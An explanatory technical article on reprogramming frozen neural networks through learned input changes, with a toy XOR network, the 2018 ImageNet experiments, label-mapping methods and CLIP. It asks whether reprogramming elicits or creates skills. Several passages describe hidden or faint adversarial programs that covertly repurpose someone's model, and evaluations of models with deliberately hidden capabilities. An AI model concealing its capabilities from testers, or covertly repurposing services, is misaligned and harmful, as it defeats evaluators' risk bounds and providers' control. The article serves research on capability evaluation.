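# Reprogramming frozen neural networks through their inputs

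## Frozen networks, learned inputs and the question of elicitation

Model reprogramming adapts a trained neural network to a new task without changing the network itself. Training produces a fixed alteration to the inputs, and a rule maps the network's original outputs to answers for the new task. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) first demonstrated this with image classifiers, presenting it as an attack in which an outsider makes someone else's network do a task its owner never offered. Later researchers used the same procedure to adapt models with few resources. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) groups it with soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before a language model's text.

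When an altered input makes a network good at a new task, it is hard to tell whether the network already had the skill or the alteration supplied it. A network small enough to work through by hand shows most of the difficulty, but explaining it requires a few basic terms.

### What stays fixed

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort photographs by kind of animal, or reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A neural network does this with layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). Biases are usually counted among the weights. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged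 and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers is equivalent to a single layer, which can only separate its inputs with straight boundaries.

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. In the textbook's example, the two largest of the six logits are 3.2 and 1.2, and softmax gives their classes probabilities of 0.74 and 0.10.

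Training finds the network's weights using examples with known answers and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation computes the slopes by working backward from the loss through the network, layer by layer.

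A frozen network is one whose weights stay fixed while it is adapted to a new task. Backpropagation can still pass through the network and give the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the input. Reprogramming usually uses this gradient to update the input instead of the weights.

### The three parts

Write x for an example of the target task, the new one, and f for the frozen network, which somebody trained earlier on a source task. The reprogrammed system computes

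h(f(g(x))).

Here g is the input program, which turns x into something f accepts and adds the learned change, usually the same one for every x. The output mapping h translates f's labels or scores into answers to the target task. Englert and Lazić (2022) describe the aim in the same form in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, as finding simple functions for the two ends that take little compute and bring the whole composition close to the desired function. In the version by Elsayed and colleagues, g places a small image in the middle of a larger one and fills the border with learned pixels, while h is a fixed table that matches some of the network's original labels to the new answers.

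In that version, the only trained numbers are the pixels of the frame. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) also allows h to be trained, as a small extra layer after the network. In both cases, each training step transforms the target examples with g, runs them through f, translates the results with h, and compares them with the correct labels. The gradient of the loss is then used to update g, and also h if it has trainable parameters, while the weights of f stay fixed. Chen assumes that target examples are no larger than the inputs f expects and that the target task has no more classes than the source task. The number of trained parameters can be as small as the number of values in one input.

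Soft prompts fit the formula directly. The function g joins the learned vectors to the text, and h may be unnecessary because the model already writes its answer in words. Ye and colleagues complain that "prompt tuning" means any change to the input in some papers and only trainable vectors in others, and that "model reprogramming" is similarly ambiguous.

### A network with one adjustable number

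Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The input program is a single number p, added to one of the inputs. It makes no difference which, because the network begins by summing them:

s = x1 + x2 + p

f(s) = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1)

The system answers "yes" when f(s) exceeds 0.4 and "no" otherwise. At p = 0 it is essentially the network that Jurafsky and Martin use to compute XOR ("exactly one input is 1"), which no single linear unit can compute. Their network has one more ReLU at the end, but this doesn't change any answers.

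The graph of f is a tent. It stays at 0 until s = 0, climbs to 1 at s = 1, comes back down through 0 at s = 2 and keeps falling. So f(s) exceeds 0.4 exactly when s lies between 0.4 and 1.6. Changing p slides the inputs along under the tent:

| p | f when both inputs are 0 | f when one input is 1 | f when both are 1 | Answers | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no, yes, no | XOR |
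| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no, no, yes | AND |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no, yes, yes | OR |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | yes, no, no | NOR |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | yes, yes, no | NAND |

One network with fixed weights thus does five different tasks.

Gradient descent can find these values of p. To get OR, suppose we start from p = 0. Only the input (1, 1) gets a wrong answer. It sits at s = 2, where the tent slopes downwards, so lowering p raises the score, and all four answers are right when p is between −0.6 and −0.4. If we start from p = −3 instead, every input lands on the flat stretch to the left of the tent, where the slope is zero, so p never changes. Training can therefore fail even when a good p exists, which makes a failed attempt at reprogramming weak evidence that the network can't be reprogrammed for the task.

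Some tasks, however, cannot be done with any choice of p. XNOR ("the inputs agree") needs "yes" at p and p + 2 but "no" at p + 1. The values of s that give "yes" form a single interval, so if it contained p and p + 2, it would also contain p + 1. The interval is also only 1.2 wide, too narrow to contain both p and p + 2. Changing the output mapping solves the task, because the network computes XOR when p = 0, and swapping the "yes" and "no" labels turns XOR into XNOR.

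The network sums its inputs, so its answer can depend only on how many of them are 1. There are eight yes-or-no functions of that count. Changing p produces six of them, the five in the table and "always no". Swapping the labels as well adds the other two, XNOR and "always yes". The remaining eight functions of two binary inputs, such as "x1 is 1 and x2 is 0", treat x1 and x2 differently, and no combination of p and label swap produces them.

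### Three methods that look similar

An adversarial example also changes the input and leaves the network alone, but it aims to make the network fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe small, worst-case changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the XOR network, adding 0.7 to the input (0, 1) raises s to 1.7 and lowers f to 0.3, which turns a correct "yes" into "no". A p that produces OR can be any size, but it has to be right on all four inputs, and the person adding it need not know the answer for any new input in advance. Some adversarial changes work on many images at once, but as Englert and Lazić point out, their purpose is still to cause mistakes, whereas reprogramming has to be accurate on a task of its own.

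Fine-tuning changes the weights, which reprogramming leaves fixed. Replacing the −2 in f with 0 would make the network compute OR at p = 0. Changing the weight on x2 from 1 to −1 would make it compute "x1 is 1 and x2 is 0", which no p can produce with the original weights.

A linear probe is a separate linear classifier trained on a network's internal features, and it changes neither the network's input nor its weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea. For language models, according to *LPASS* (2025), researchers typically put a probe after each layer and have it predict some simple property of the input. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that, before Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had generated a word, probes on the model identified what kinds of outside capability a user's request called for, on all three of the study's scales at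 once, for 94% of 920 test requests.

In the small network, the two ReLU units output (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) when zero, one and two inputs are 1. These three points do not lie on a line, so a straight cut can split them in any way, and a probe can learn every function of the count, including XNOR, while p stays at 0. Reprogramming can also include such a probe. Chen notes that a trainable output layer may read the network's next-to-last layer instead of its final scores. In that case, h is effectively a linear probe, and the input program may contribute very little to a good result.

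### Did the network already have the skill?

At p = −1 the small network computes AND. Did it have that skill beforehand?

The network arguably had these behaviours already, since its weights never changed and the tent performs computation that one added number could not do alone. Setting p only selects one of six behaviours, which takes at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, analyse an idealised learner that starts with a short list of candidate rules, where a single well-chosen example can eliminate all but one. They suggest that a little fine-tuning sometimes improves a language model so much for the same reason, because the examples select which of its existing abilities to use. The small network behaves similarly. If (0, 0) and (0, 1) are both labelled "yes", the only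 values of p that fit are those that produce NAND. The shape of the tent then makes the network answer "no" to (1, 1), an input for which it had no label.

The case against calling this elicitation starts from the fact that the unaltered network computes only XOR, however often one runs it. The information that the task was AND came from the labels that fixed p. The argument from unchanged weights would also credit the network in cases where it contributes nothing. If g is powerful enough to compute AND by itself, it can pass the network the answer as a 1 or a 0. The tent sends 1 to 1 and 0 to 0, so the system scores perfectly with the weights still frozen, although g has done all the computation. The label swap at the output causes a similar problem. With p alone, two of the eight functions of the count are impossible, so a good fit tells us a little about the network. Adding the label swap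 makes all eight possible, and a good fit then shows only that the network treats its two inputs alike, which is already clear from the formula.

So unchanged weights settle very little. How much credit the network deserves depends on how much g and h could have done without it.

Elicitation means bringing out a skill or knowledge that the model already has. New learning means using the adaptation data to give the model a skill or knowledge that it lacked. Donoway and colleagues call new learning "teaching", and Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call it "creation".

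It is harder to say what "already has" means. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A learned p is hard to classify under this definition, because it steers the network but is itself explicitly trained on labelled examples. Soft prompts are hard to classify for the same reason.

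Li and Liu ask what a model can practically produce within finite budgets for things like sampling, search and optimization. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within that range more frequent, and creation if it extends the range. The word "practically" matters because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to an enormous number of texts, so almost any behaviour is possible in principle. By this test, whether AND counts as elicited or created depends on the budget. Repeated runs at p = 0 will never produce it, but anyone allowed to try a few values of p will find it within minutes. Li and Liu accept that the answer can depend on the budget in this way, and they also warn that a higher score after training does not by itself show whether elicitation or creation took place.

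For the small network, "elicitation" seems the better word when only p changes, because little comes from the data and the rest comes from the tent. The word fits less well as g and h gain freedom. Real input programs have thousands of adjustable numbers, and nobody can draw the graph of the network behind them.

### Why testers and supervisors need the distinction

People who test AI models for dangerous skills want to know the most a model could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score particular models will reach, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". The bound fails if somebody later brings out a skill that the testers missed. Donoway and colleagues observe that a latent skill and an absent one can start from the same score. They note that a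 person with little data and computing power may be able to surface the latent skill, while teaching the absent one takes more information and the resources needed are easier to predict. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap it measured.

A tester can also err in the other direction. *The Elicitation Game* describes tests on models whose skills the researchers had deliberately hidden. Prompting recovered the skills on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning recovered them from the most resistant model, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. Those researchers knew the skills were there, but someone testing an ordinary model does not. Training the model on enough examples of a task may create the skill, which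 the tester may then report as one that had been hidden.

How good a supervisor's labels need to be depends on whether the model already has the skill. If it does, the labels only need to indicate which skill to use, and a supervisor who is mediocre at the task may still get excellent work out of the model. The subtitle of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), "Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision", expresses this hope. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) goes further and reports results without human labels that match or exceed those from human supervision. If the model lacks the skill, it has to learn it from the labels, along with any mistakes they contain.

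The small network shows how a supervisor could be misled. Suppose the supervisor wants XNOR but can check only the first two cases, and labels (0, 0) "yes" and (0, 1) "no". Training p on these labels finds a value that fits both perfectly. But the network now computes NOR, so it wrongly answers "no" to (1, 1), a case the supervisor could not check.

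## The 2018 experiments on ImageNet classifiers

The first input programs for full-sized networks had hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, compared with only p for the small network. Elsayed and colleagues at Google Brain used six publicly available classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The networks classified 75.6% to 80.4% of photographs correctly. All six were convolutional networks, whose early layers slide small filters across a picture, so that each unit responds to one small patch of it. The researchers had every network's weights, which they needed to compute gradients.

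### The frame and the labels

One of the target tasks was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The networks expected colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, with three values per pixel, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. So the researchers put each digit in the centre of an otherwise empty picture of that size, X̃, and added the input program P:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X_adv = X̃ + P

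W is an array of 299 × 299 × 3 adjustable numbers. M is a mask of the same size, with 0 in the central square and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the entries of W can take any value during training while the frame stays within the range of a real picture. It also maps 0 to 0, so the program adds nothing to the digit in the central square. The mask isn't essential, but the researchers included it to make the program's action easier to see.

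The output mapping was simple and required no training. The researchers assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten target classes in order. When the task was to count squares, "white shark" meant three, "tiger shark" meant four and "ostrich" meant ten. The method also allows several ImageNet labels for one target class.

Write S(y) for the ImageNet label or labels assigned to the correct answer y. Training looks for the W that minimises

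−log Pr(S(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

averaged over the training examples. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in W, multiplied by a small constant λ (0.05 for most of the MNIST runs). It discourages large values and so makes the program less likely to fit accidents of the training examples. The researchers updated W with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

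To train the program for MNIST on a network called Inception V3, Elsayed and colleagues ran 60,000 steps with 400 digits in each, so each of the 60,000 training digits came up about 400 times. Using the finished program takes much less computing. One adds the frame to a new digit, runs the network, which does nearly all of the computing, and looks up the label.

### Results on three tasks

The table gives the test accuracies in per cent. It includes two versions of the tasks with shuffled pixels, which come up further below.

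| Network | Counting squares | MNIST | Shuffled MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Shuffled CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 97.09 | 69.11 | 55.78 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 97.15 | 66.83 | 56.18 |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 96.83 | 67.19 | 55.07 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 96.91 | 62.10 | 56.24 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 96.78 | 63.01 | 56.12 |
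| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 97.17 | 58.58 | 56.14 |

The counting scores are the weakest evidence, although they look the most impressive. Each picture was 36 by 36 pixels and held between one and ten small squares, placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. That allows only 58,650 different pictures. Training on Inception V3 went through 20 million, so most of the 100,000 test pictures had probably already appeared in training. The task is also easy enough for a linear classifier to do perfectly, because adding up the values of one pixel from each grid position gives the number of squares.

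MNIST is a better test because the test digits are separate from the training digits. Inception V3 scored 97.81% on the training digits and 97.53% on the test digits. A program that had only memorised its examples would show a much larger gap.

CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and trucks. Guessing gets 10% of them right, and the reprogrammed networks got between 59% and 69%. Elsayed and colleagues described this as close to what one expects of a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer and no information about which pixels are neighbours is used. They based the comparison on *How far can we go without convolution* (Lin, Memisevic and Konda, 2015), which reported about 70% for such a network, well above the previous best for that approach. Lin and colleagues reached 78% by adding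 distorted training pictures, and they put a decent convolutional network about ten points higher. A score of 69% was therefore poor for a good convolutional network, even by the standards of 2018.

The CIFAR-10 score was particularly poor given that these networks could already tell aeroplanes from trucks in full-sized photographs. If reprogramming simply brought out what a network had learned, CIFAR-10 should have been easy. Part of the trouble was that the ImageNet labels standing for the new classes were arbitrary. In *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, the blogger rajatvd repeated the experiments in July 2018 on a smaller network, ResNet-18, and raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.84% to 67.63% by choosing labels that suited the classes. Elsayed and colleagues couldn't tell whether no better frame existed or training had failed to find it. The same ambiguity arose with ResNet-18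 when training started at p = −3 and never moved. Either way, the CIFAR-10 scores are a poor guide to what the networks had learned about aeroplanes.

On MNIST, rajatvd got 96.81% with ResNet-18, in line with the original results. The finished program, a frame around the digits, did not work on other networks. AlexNet classified nearly all of the framed digits as jigsaw puzzles, and larger ResNets did much the same. The frame's effect depends on the particular weights it was trained against. This fits the original paper's observation that programs for Inception networks looked quite different from programs for ResNets.

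### Smaller, fainter and hidden programs

A frame that covers 99% of the picture is easy to notice, so Elsayed and colleagues tried to make it less conspicuous by shrinking it, using Inception V3 and MNIST. Accuracy was 96% when the frame covered 55% of the pixels, 95% when it covered 24%, and 83% when it covered 5%.

The researchers also tested a large but faint program, with its values limited to a small percentage of the pixel range. In another version, they hid the digit as well by shuffling the pixels of the digit and the program together, scaling everything down, and adding the result to an ImageNet photograph, the same one for every digit. The picture still looked like that photograph, but the network's labels depended on the hidden digit. Accuracy in the tests with faint and hidden programs ranged from 77% to 96%, and hiding the digit lowered it somewhat.

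Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, made almost no difference to reprogramming. It mixes such examples into a network's training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. An Inception V3 network trained this way reached 97.52% accuracy on MNIST after reprogramming, one fewer correct digit in 10,000 than the ordinary version, although its program was also trained for somewhat longer. This is not very surprising, because the defence prepares a network for small changes to photographs, while a frame can be as strong as the pixel range allows and surrounds a picture that isn't a photograph.

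Elsayed and colleagues worried mainly that people might steal computing resources. For example, someone might use the classifier behind an online photo service to solve the puzzles that keep out bots, and then create spam accounts. They also feared that outsiders could use a service for tasks its provider considers unethical. Their own experiments, however, relied on the network's weights, which a customer would not normally have.

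### Digits with shuffled pixels

Training on photographs gives a network detectors for edges, curves and textures. Digits consist of edges and curves, so the frame may have worked on MNIST just by connecting the existing detectors to new labels. Elsayed and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the pixels of the digits at random, using the same rearrangement for every image. The shuffling leaves no strokes to detect, but it preserves all the information, so a linear classifier would do exactly as well as before once its weights were rearranged to match.

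Accuracy hardly changed. All six networks scored about 97% on shuffled digits, and four scored higher than they had on normal ones. Reprogramming on MNIST therefore didn't depend on digits looking a bit like parts of photographs.

Shuffling did lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 2 to 13 points, to about 56% for every network. In an earlier version of the paper, which reported shuffling results only for digits, Elsayed and colleagues wrote that transfer of knowledge from the original data does not explain reprogramming. In the final version, which includes the CIFAR-10 results, they wrote that such transfer "does not completely explain" it.

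Even this weaker conclusion leaves open how much the learned visual features contributed to the CIFAR-10 scores. Convolution helps only when neighbouring pixels are related, so shuffling the pixels handicaps a convolutional network whatever it has learned. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) measured this handicap on networks that started from random weights, by counting how many adjustable numbers a network needed to reach 90% of the accuracy of full training on MNIST. A small convolutional network needed 290 for normal digits and 1,400 for shuffled ones. A fully connected network, whose design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, needed 750 in both cases. Some of the drop on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from the design of the networks rather than from features they learned on ImageNet.

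The table has another pattern that points the same way. On normal CIFAR-10 pictures the best and worst networks are more than 10 points apart, but on shuffled ones they are little more than 1 point apart. On MNIST the gap shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.4. Once the layout of the picture is gone, it hardly matters which of the six networks one reprograms. (For shuffled CIFAR-10 the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each network, which may have evened out the scores, but for MNIST they kept the settings they had used for normal digits.)

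The shuffled digits are the paper's most important result for the question of elicitation. The researchers picked the rearrangement at random, and nothing in ImageNet could have contained it, so it is hard to see how a photograph classifier could already have had the skill of reading digits scrambled that way. The information about the rearrangement must have come from the labelled digits, and training could store it only in the frame. At least some of this was therefore new learning, even though no weight changed.

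The networks' earlier training still mattered, however. When the researchers tried normal MNIST on the same six designs with random weights, most did far worse, a finding that Englert and Lazić later took up. Training on photographs seems to have made the networks easier to reprogram in some way that doesn't depend on recognising strokes.

### How much a frame can hold

Although only the input changed, the change involved training 265,851 numbers. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels contains 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers, and removing the 28 by 28 centre takes away 2,352 of them.

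A plain linear classifier for MNIST has a weight for each of the 784 pixels and one bias for each of the ten digits, which makes 7,850 trained numbers. The frame has about 34 times as many adjustable numbers as this classifier, which needs no ImageNet network. The smallest frame, on 5% of the pixels, still had between 11,000 and 13,500, depending on whether the digit's own pixels count towards the 5%. Its accuracy was 83%, clearly below the 92.83% that the linear classifier in *Learning a Code* (2018) reached on the test digits.

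LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with two hidden layers and 266,610 weights and biases, is a closer match for the full frame. In *Provable Filter Pruning for Efficient Neural Networks* (2019), it misclassified 1.59% of the MNIST test digits after training from scratch, compared with 2.47% for the best reprogrammed network. With this many trainable parameters, training a small network from scratch would have been a better way to classify digits than reprogramming a large one.

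The frame can also hold far more information than the 2.6 bits that p could carry in the small network. The numbers in the frame take up about 8.5 million bits when stored in the usual 32 bits each. That is more than enough to hold the information in the labels of all 60,000 training digits, which is about 200,000 bits.

Nor is the line between changing the input and changing the weights as firm as it sounds. The first layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix A and adds biases b. With the program added, it computes

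A(X̃ + P) + b = AX̃ + (AP + b).

This is what the layer would compute for the bare digit if its biases were changed from b to AP + b. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, an input program is equivalent to a change in the first layer's biases, and biases usually count as weights. A convolutional network normally uses the same bias at every position in the picture, but the frame can add a different value at each, so it also introduces adjustable values that the original network didn't have.

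None of this shows that the frame actually used its capacity. The count is a ceiling, and the penalty on W pushes training to stay well below it. Cutting the program to a quarter of the picture cost only two or three points, so most of the 265,851 numbers weren't needed. But a smaller number wouldn't prove that the skill was already there. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the fully connected network had 199,210 weights, all fixed at random values except that training could shift them along 750 randomly chosen directions. Those 750 numbers were enough for 90% of full performance, and the network had no earlier training from which a knowledge of digits could have come. (The comparison is not exact, because these shifts reached every layer, whereas a frame acts only at the input.)

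The frame is the same around every digit, so however many numbers it has, it can't work out the answer and pass it on, as an overly powerful g could in the AND example. If the network were linear, the frame would add the same constant to a class's score whatever the digit was, and training the frame could never teach the system to tell a 3 from an 8. All the computing that separates the two happens inside the frozen layers. But neither this nor the 97% accuracy settles where the knowledge of digits came from. The frame may have selected operations that the network could already perform, or it may have served as a large set of new biases that training fitted to the digits.

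## Later image methods: matching labels and shaping the input

Elsayed and colleagues matched ImageNet labels to the new classes arbitrarily and trained only the frame around the input image. Later researchers improved the output mapping and the input program separately, which helps show where the accuracy comes from. Better label matching adds almost no computation, so if it alone raises accuracy sharply, the network was probably already assigning different ImageNet labels to images from different new classes.

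### Choosing labels by counting

To turn the network's 1,000 ImageNet scores into scores for the new classes, one can use a table of weights ω, with a row for each original label s and a column for each new class t:

score of class t = Σ ω(s, t) × score of label s

The sum runs over all the original labels. An arbitrary mapping has a single 1 in each column, in a row chosen without looking at any data, and 0 everywhere else. Better mappings start from counts: run labelled target examples through the network, and note which label gets the highest score for each. Suppose that 100 pictures each of cars, trucks and dogs gave the counts in the left half of this table (the numbers are invented):

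| Top label | Cars | Trucks | Dogs | Weight for car | Weight for truck | Weight for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving van | 50 | 75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 |
| sports car | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 |
| tow truck | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 |
| chihuahua | 0 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| basenji | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Frequency-based mapping finds the largest count, pairs its label with its class, removes both and repeats. Here it gives "moving van" (75) to trucks and then "chihuahua" (55) to dogs. "Moving van" is also the most common label for cars, but it is already assigned to trucks, so cars get "sports car". The system then compares only the scores of the three chosen labels, so it classifies the 50 cars whose top label is "moving van" as trucks, and ten trucks as cars. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*,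 found this conflict on CIFAR-10, where the mapping had assigned trucks the label that best suited automobiles.

A many-to-one mapping assigns each original label to the class whose pictures receive it most often. Both "moving van" and "tow truck" then mean truck, "sports car" means car, and the two breeds mean dog. Using only the top label, the system correctly classifies 90 trucks, 40 cars and all 100 dogs, or 230 of the 300 pictures. No rule based only on the top label can do better on these pictures, because each label is already assigned to its most common class.

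Probabilistic mapping, the method of Cai and colleagues, uses all the scores. It first divides each count by the total of its row. Of the 125 pictures with "moving van" on top, 40% are cars and 60% are trucks. It then scales each column to add up to 1. For cars, the row shares are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.6, so the weights are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. (The published version also adds a small constant to the row totals, to avoid dividing by zero for labels that never come up.)

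Suppose an image of a car scores 3.0 for "moving van", 2.8 for "sports car" and 1.0 for "tow truck". The frequency-based mapping classifies it as a truck because "moving van" has a higher score than "sports car". With the weights in the table, car scores 0.25 × 3.0 + 0.50 × 2.8 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 2.4 and truck scores about 2.1, so the image is correctly classified as a car. A refined version, BLM+, adds up the network's probabilities for its K highest-ranked labels instead of counting only the top one. K is 15% of the number of new classes, rounded down, so it is 15 for a task with 102 classes but only 1 for a task with ten.

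All these counts go out of date during training. Frequency-based mapping makes them beforehand with a blank frame, but the network's output labels change as the frame is trained. In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) found that many of the best ImageNet labels for various flowers changed when the frame was trained. Their remedy, iterative mapping, recounts with the current frame, matches the labels again, trains the frame for one pass through the data, and repeats. The matches change a lot in the early passes and then settle, often on something intelligible. Marigolds, for example, ended up matched with "orange", which has a similar colour and shape. Probabilistic mapping also recounts after every pass. Recounting adds very little computation, since training has to run the network on those pictures anyway.

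### How much the matching matters

Cai and colleagues compared the mappings on twelve target datasets, using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and a learned frame around each picture. They trained a new frame for each mapping, and also tried a trained linear layer in place of the mapping. The last two columns of the table come from Chen and colleagues, who used the same network and data split but no frame. All figures are test accuracies in per cent, and the averages cover all twelve datasets.

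| Dataset | Arbitrary | Frequency | Iterative | Probabilistic (BLM+) | Frame and trained layer | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets (37 breeds) | 9.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Flowers102 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 50.1 | 76.7 | 88.0 | 97.1 |
| StanfordCars (196 models) | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 33.8 | 81.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 82.4 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 98.8 |
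| CIFAR-10 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 96.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.2 | 82.1 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| Average of twelve | 27.2 | 37.2 | 40.6 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 67.9 | 83.8 |

Better matching alone raised the average from 27.2% to 46.7%. Much of the gain came from the pets. ImageNet has labels for many of the same breeds, such as beagles and boxers, so the network could already recognise them. With arbitrary labels, a single frame has to make the network give each of the 37 breeds an unrelated label, and it mostly fails. Matching labels by counting raises accuracy from 9.3% to 62.9%. Choosing 37 labels out of 1,000 takes at most 37 × log₂ 1,000, or about 370 bits, far less than the capacity of the frame. This makes the pets one of the clearest cases of elicitation among the image experiments.

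The results for house numbers are quite different. ImageNet has no digit labels for better matching to find, and the four mappings score within about two points of each other. The 74% accuracy must therefore come from the frame and the layers behind it.

The result was similar when Cai and colleagues froze the probabilistic weights after the first count. Accuracy fell by less than two points on the pets, but by about ten on house numbers and traffic signs and 14 on flowers. The initial counts are nearly right when the network already has suitable labels, but otherwise the frame changes the outputs so much that those counts soon become useless.

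Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, tested the effect of label matching on dogs and cats from the pets dataset. They trained a visual prompt, a learned border, on an ImageNet network. Accuracy was 100% when dogs were assigned to a dog label ("chihuahua") and cats to a cat label, but fell to 62.5% when the two labels were swapped, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping "yes" and "no" was harmless in the small network of the first section because the swap happened after the network had finished. Here the swap has to be undone at the input, and one fixed border is bad at making dogs look like cats and cats look like dogs.

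### When the mapping is itself a classifier

A trained layer after the network does better than any of the counting methods on average, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 scores from 512 internal features z by a linear step, Wz + b. Applying the weights ω to these scores gives

ωᵀ(Wz + b) = (ωᵀW)z + ωᵀb,

which is again linear in z. So every mapping in the table is, strictly speaking, a linear classifier on the network's last features. The mappings differ in how much freedom the target labels have to shape it. An arbitrary mapping gives them none. Frequency-based and iterative mapping let them pick one original label per class. Probabilistic mapping lets them set fractional weights, but no weight can be negative, and the weights come from counting rather than from minimising the loss. Gradient descent on an unrestricted layer can reach any ω at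 all. As long as the 512 columns of W are independent of one another, the layer can then imitate any linear probe.

At that point the mapping is itself a trained classifier. For the 102 flower classes it has 102,000 weights, about twice as many as a probe placed directly on the 512 features. Measuring what the input program contributes therefore requires comparing the whole system with a probe on unaltered pictures. The frame and trained layer together average 56.3%, which is lower than the probe's 67.9%.

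Part of the reason is probably that framing makes the pictures small. The CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers are 32 pixels wide and fill only 2% of the network's 224-by-224-pixel input, while the 128-pixel pictures in most of the other datasets fill about a third. Cai and colleagues also tried enlarging the pictures and adding the learned pattern on top of them. With a trained layer, this version averaged 60.8%. It still scored lower than the probe on ten of the twelve datasets, so the layer probably accounts for most of the accuracy on those. It scored clearly higher on the other two, traffic signs (89.5% against 77.4%) and house numbers (83.7% against 65.0%).

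On house numbers, the frame beats the probe even without the trained layer. With iterative mapping, which only pairs each digit with one ImageNet label, it scored 75.2%, ten points more than the probe. On a larger network trained on Instagram photographs, Chen and colleagues found that the frame scored 81.4% and the probe 51.0%. A probe can only use distinctions already present in the network's final features, so the frame must have changed what the frozen layers compute, separating digits that had overlapped in those features. The frame therefore did more than pick out a skill the network was already displaying, though the skill may still have been dormant.

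Full fine-tuning beat every form of reprogramming in the table, with one apparent exception, and its lead was wide on the finer distinctions. In telling 196 car models apart, reprogramming with a frame and one-to-one labels scored 4.5%, while fine-tuning reached 81.0%. The exception is ABIDE, a very small medical dataset that turns brain measurements into pictures. On ResNet-18, iterative mapping scored 76.9% there, the probe 65.4% and fine-tuning 60.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that reprogramming suits tasks with so few examples. This is plausible, since there is less to overfit, but the evidence is weak. Fine-tuning won on ABIDE by six or seven points with both of the other networks they tried, and the scores had standard deviations of two to four points between runs.

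### Learned borders on CLIP

CLIP is a model that links pictures with text. It has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, a vector. Training on 400 million pictures with captions brought the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify a picture x, one writes a sentence for each class y and computes

score of y = cos(vector of x, vector of "This is a photo of a y") / τ.

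The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a fixed scaling number. CLIP predicts the class with the highest score. Using CLIP this way, without any examples of the target task, is called zero-shot classification.

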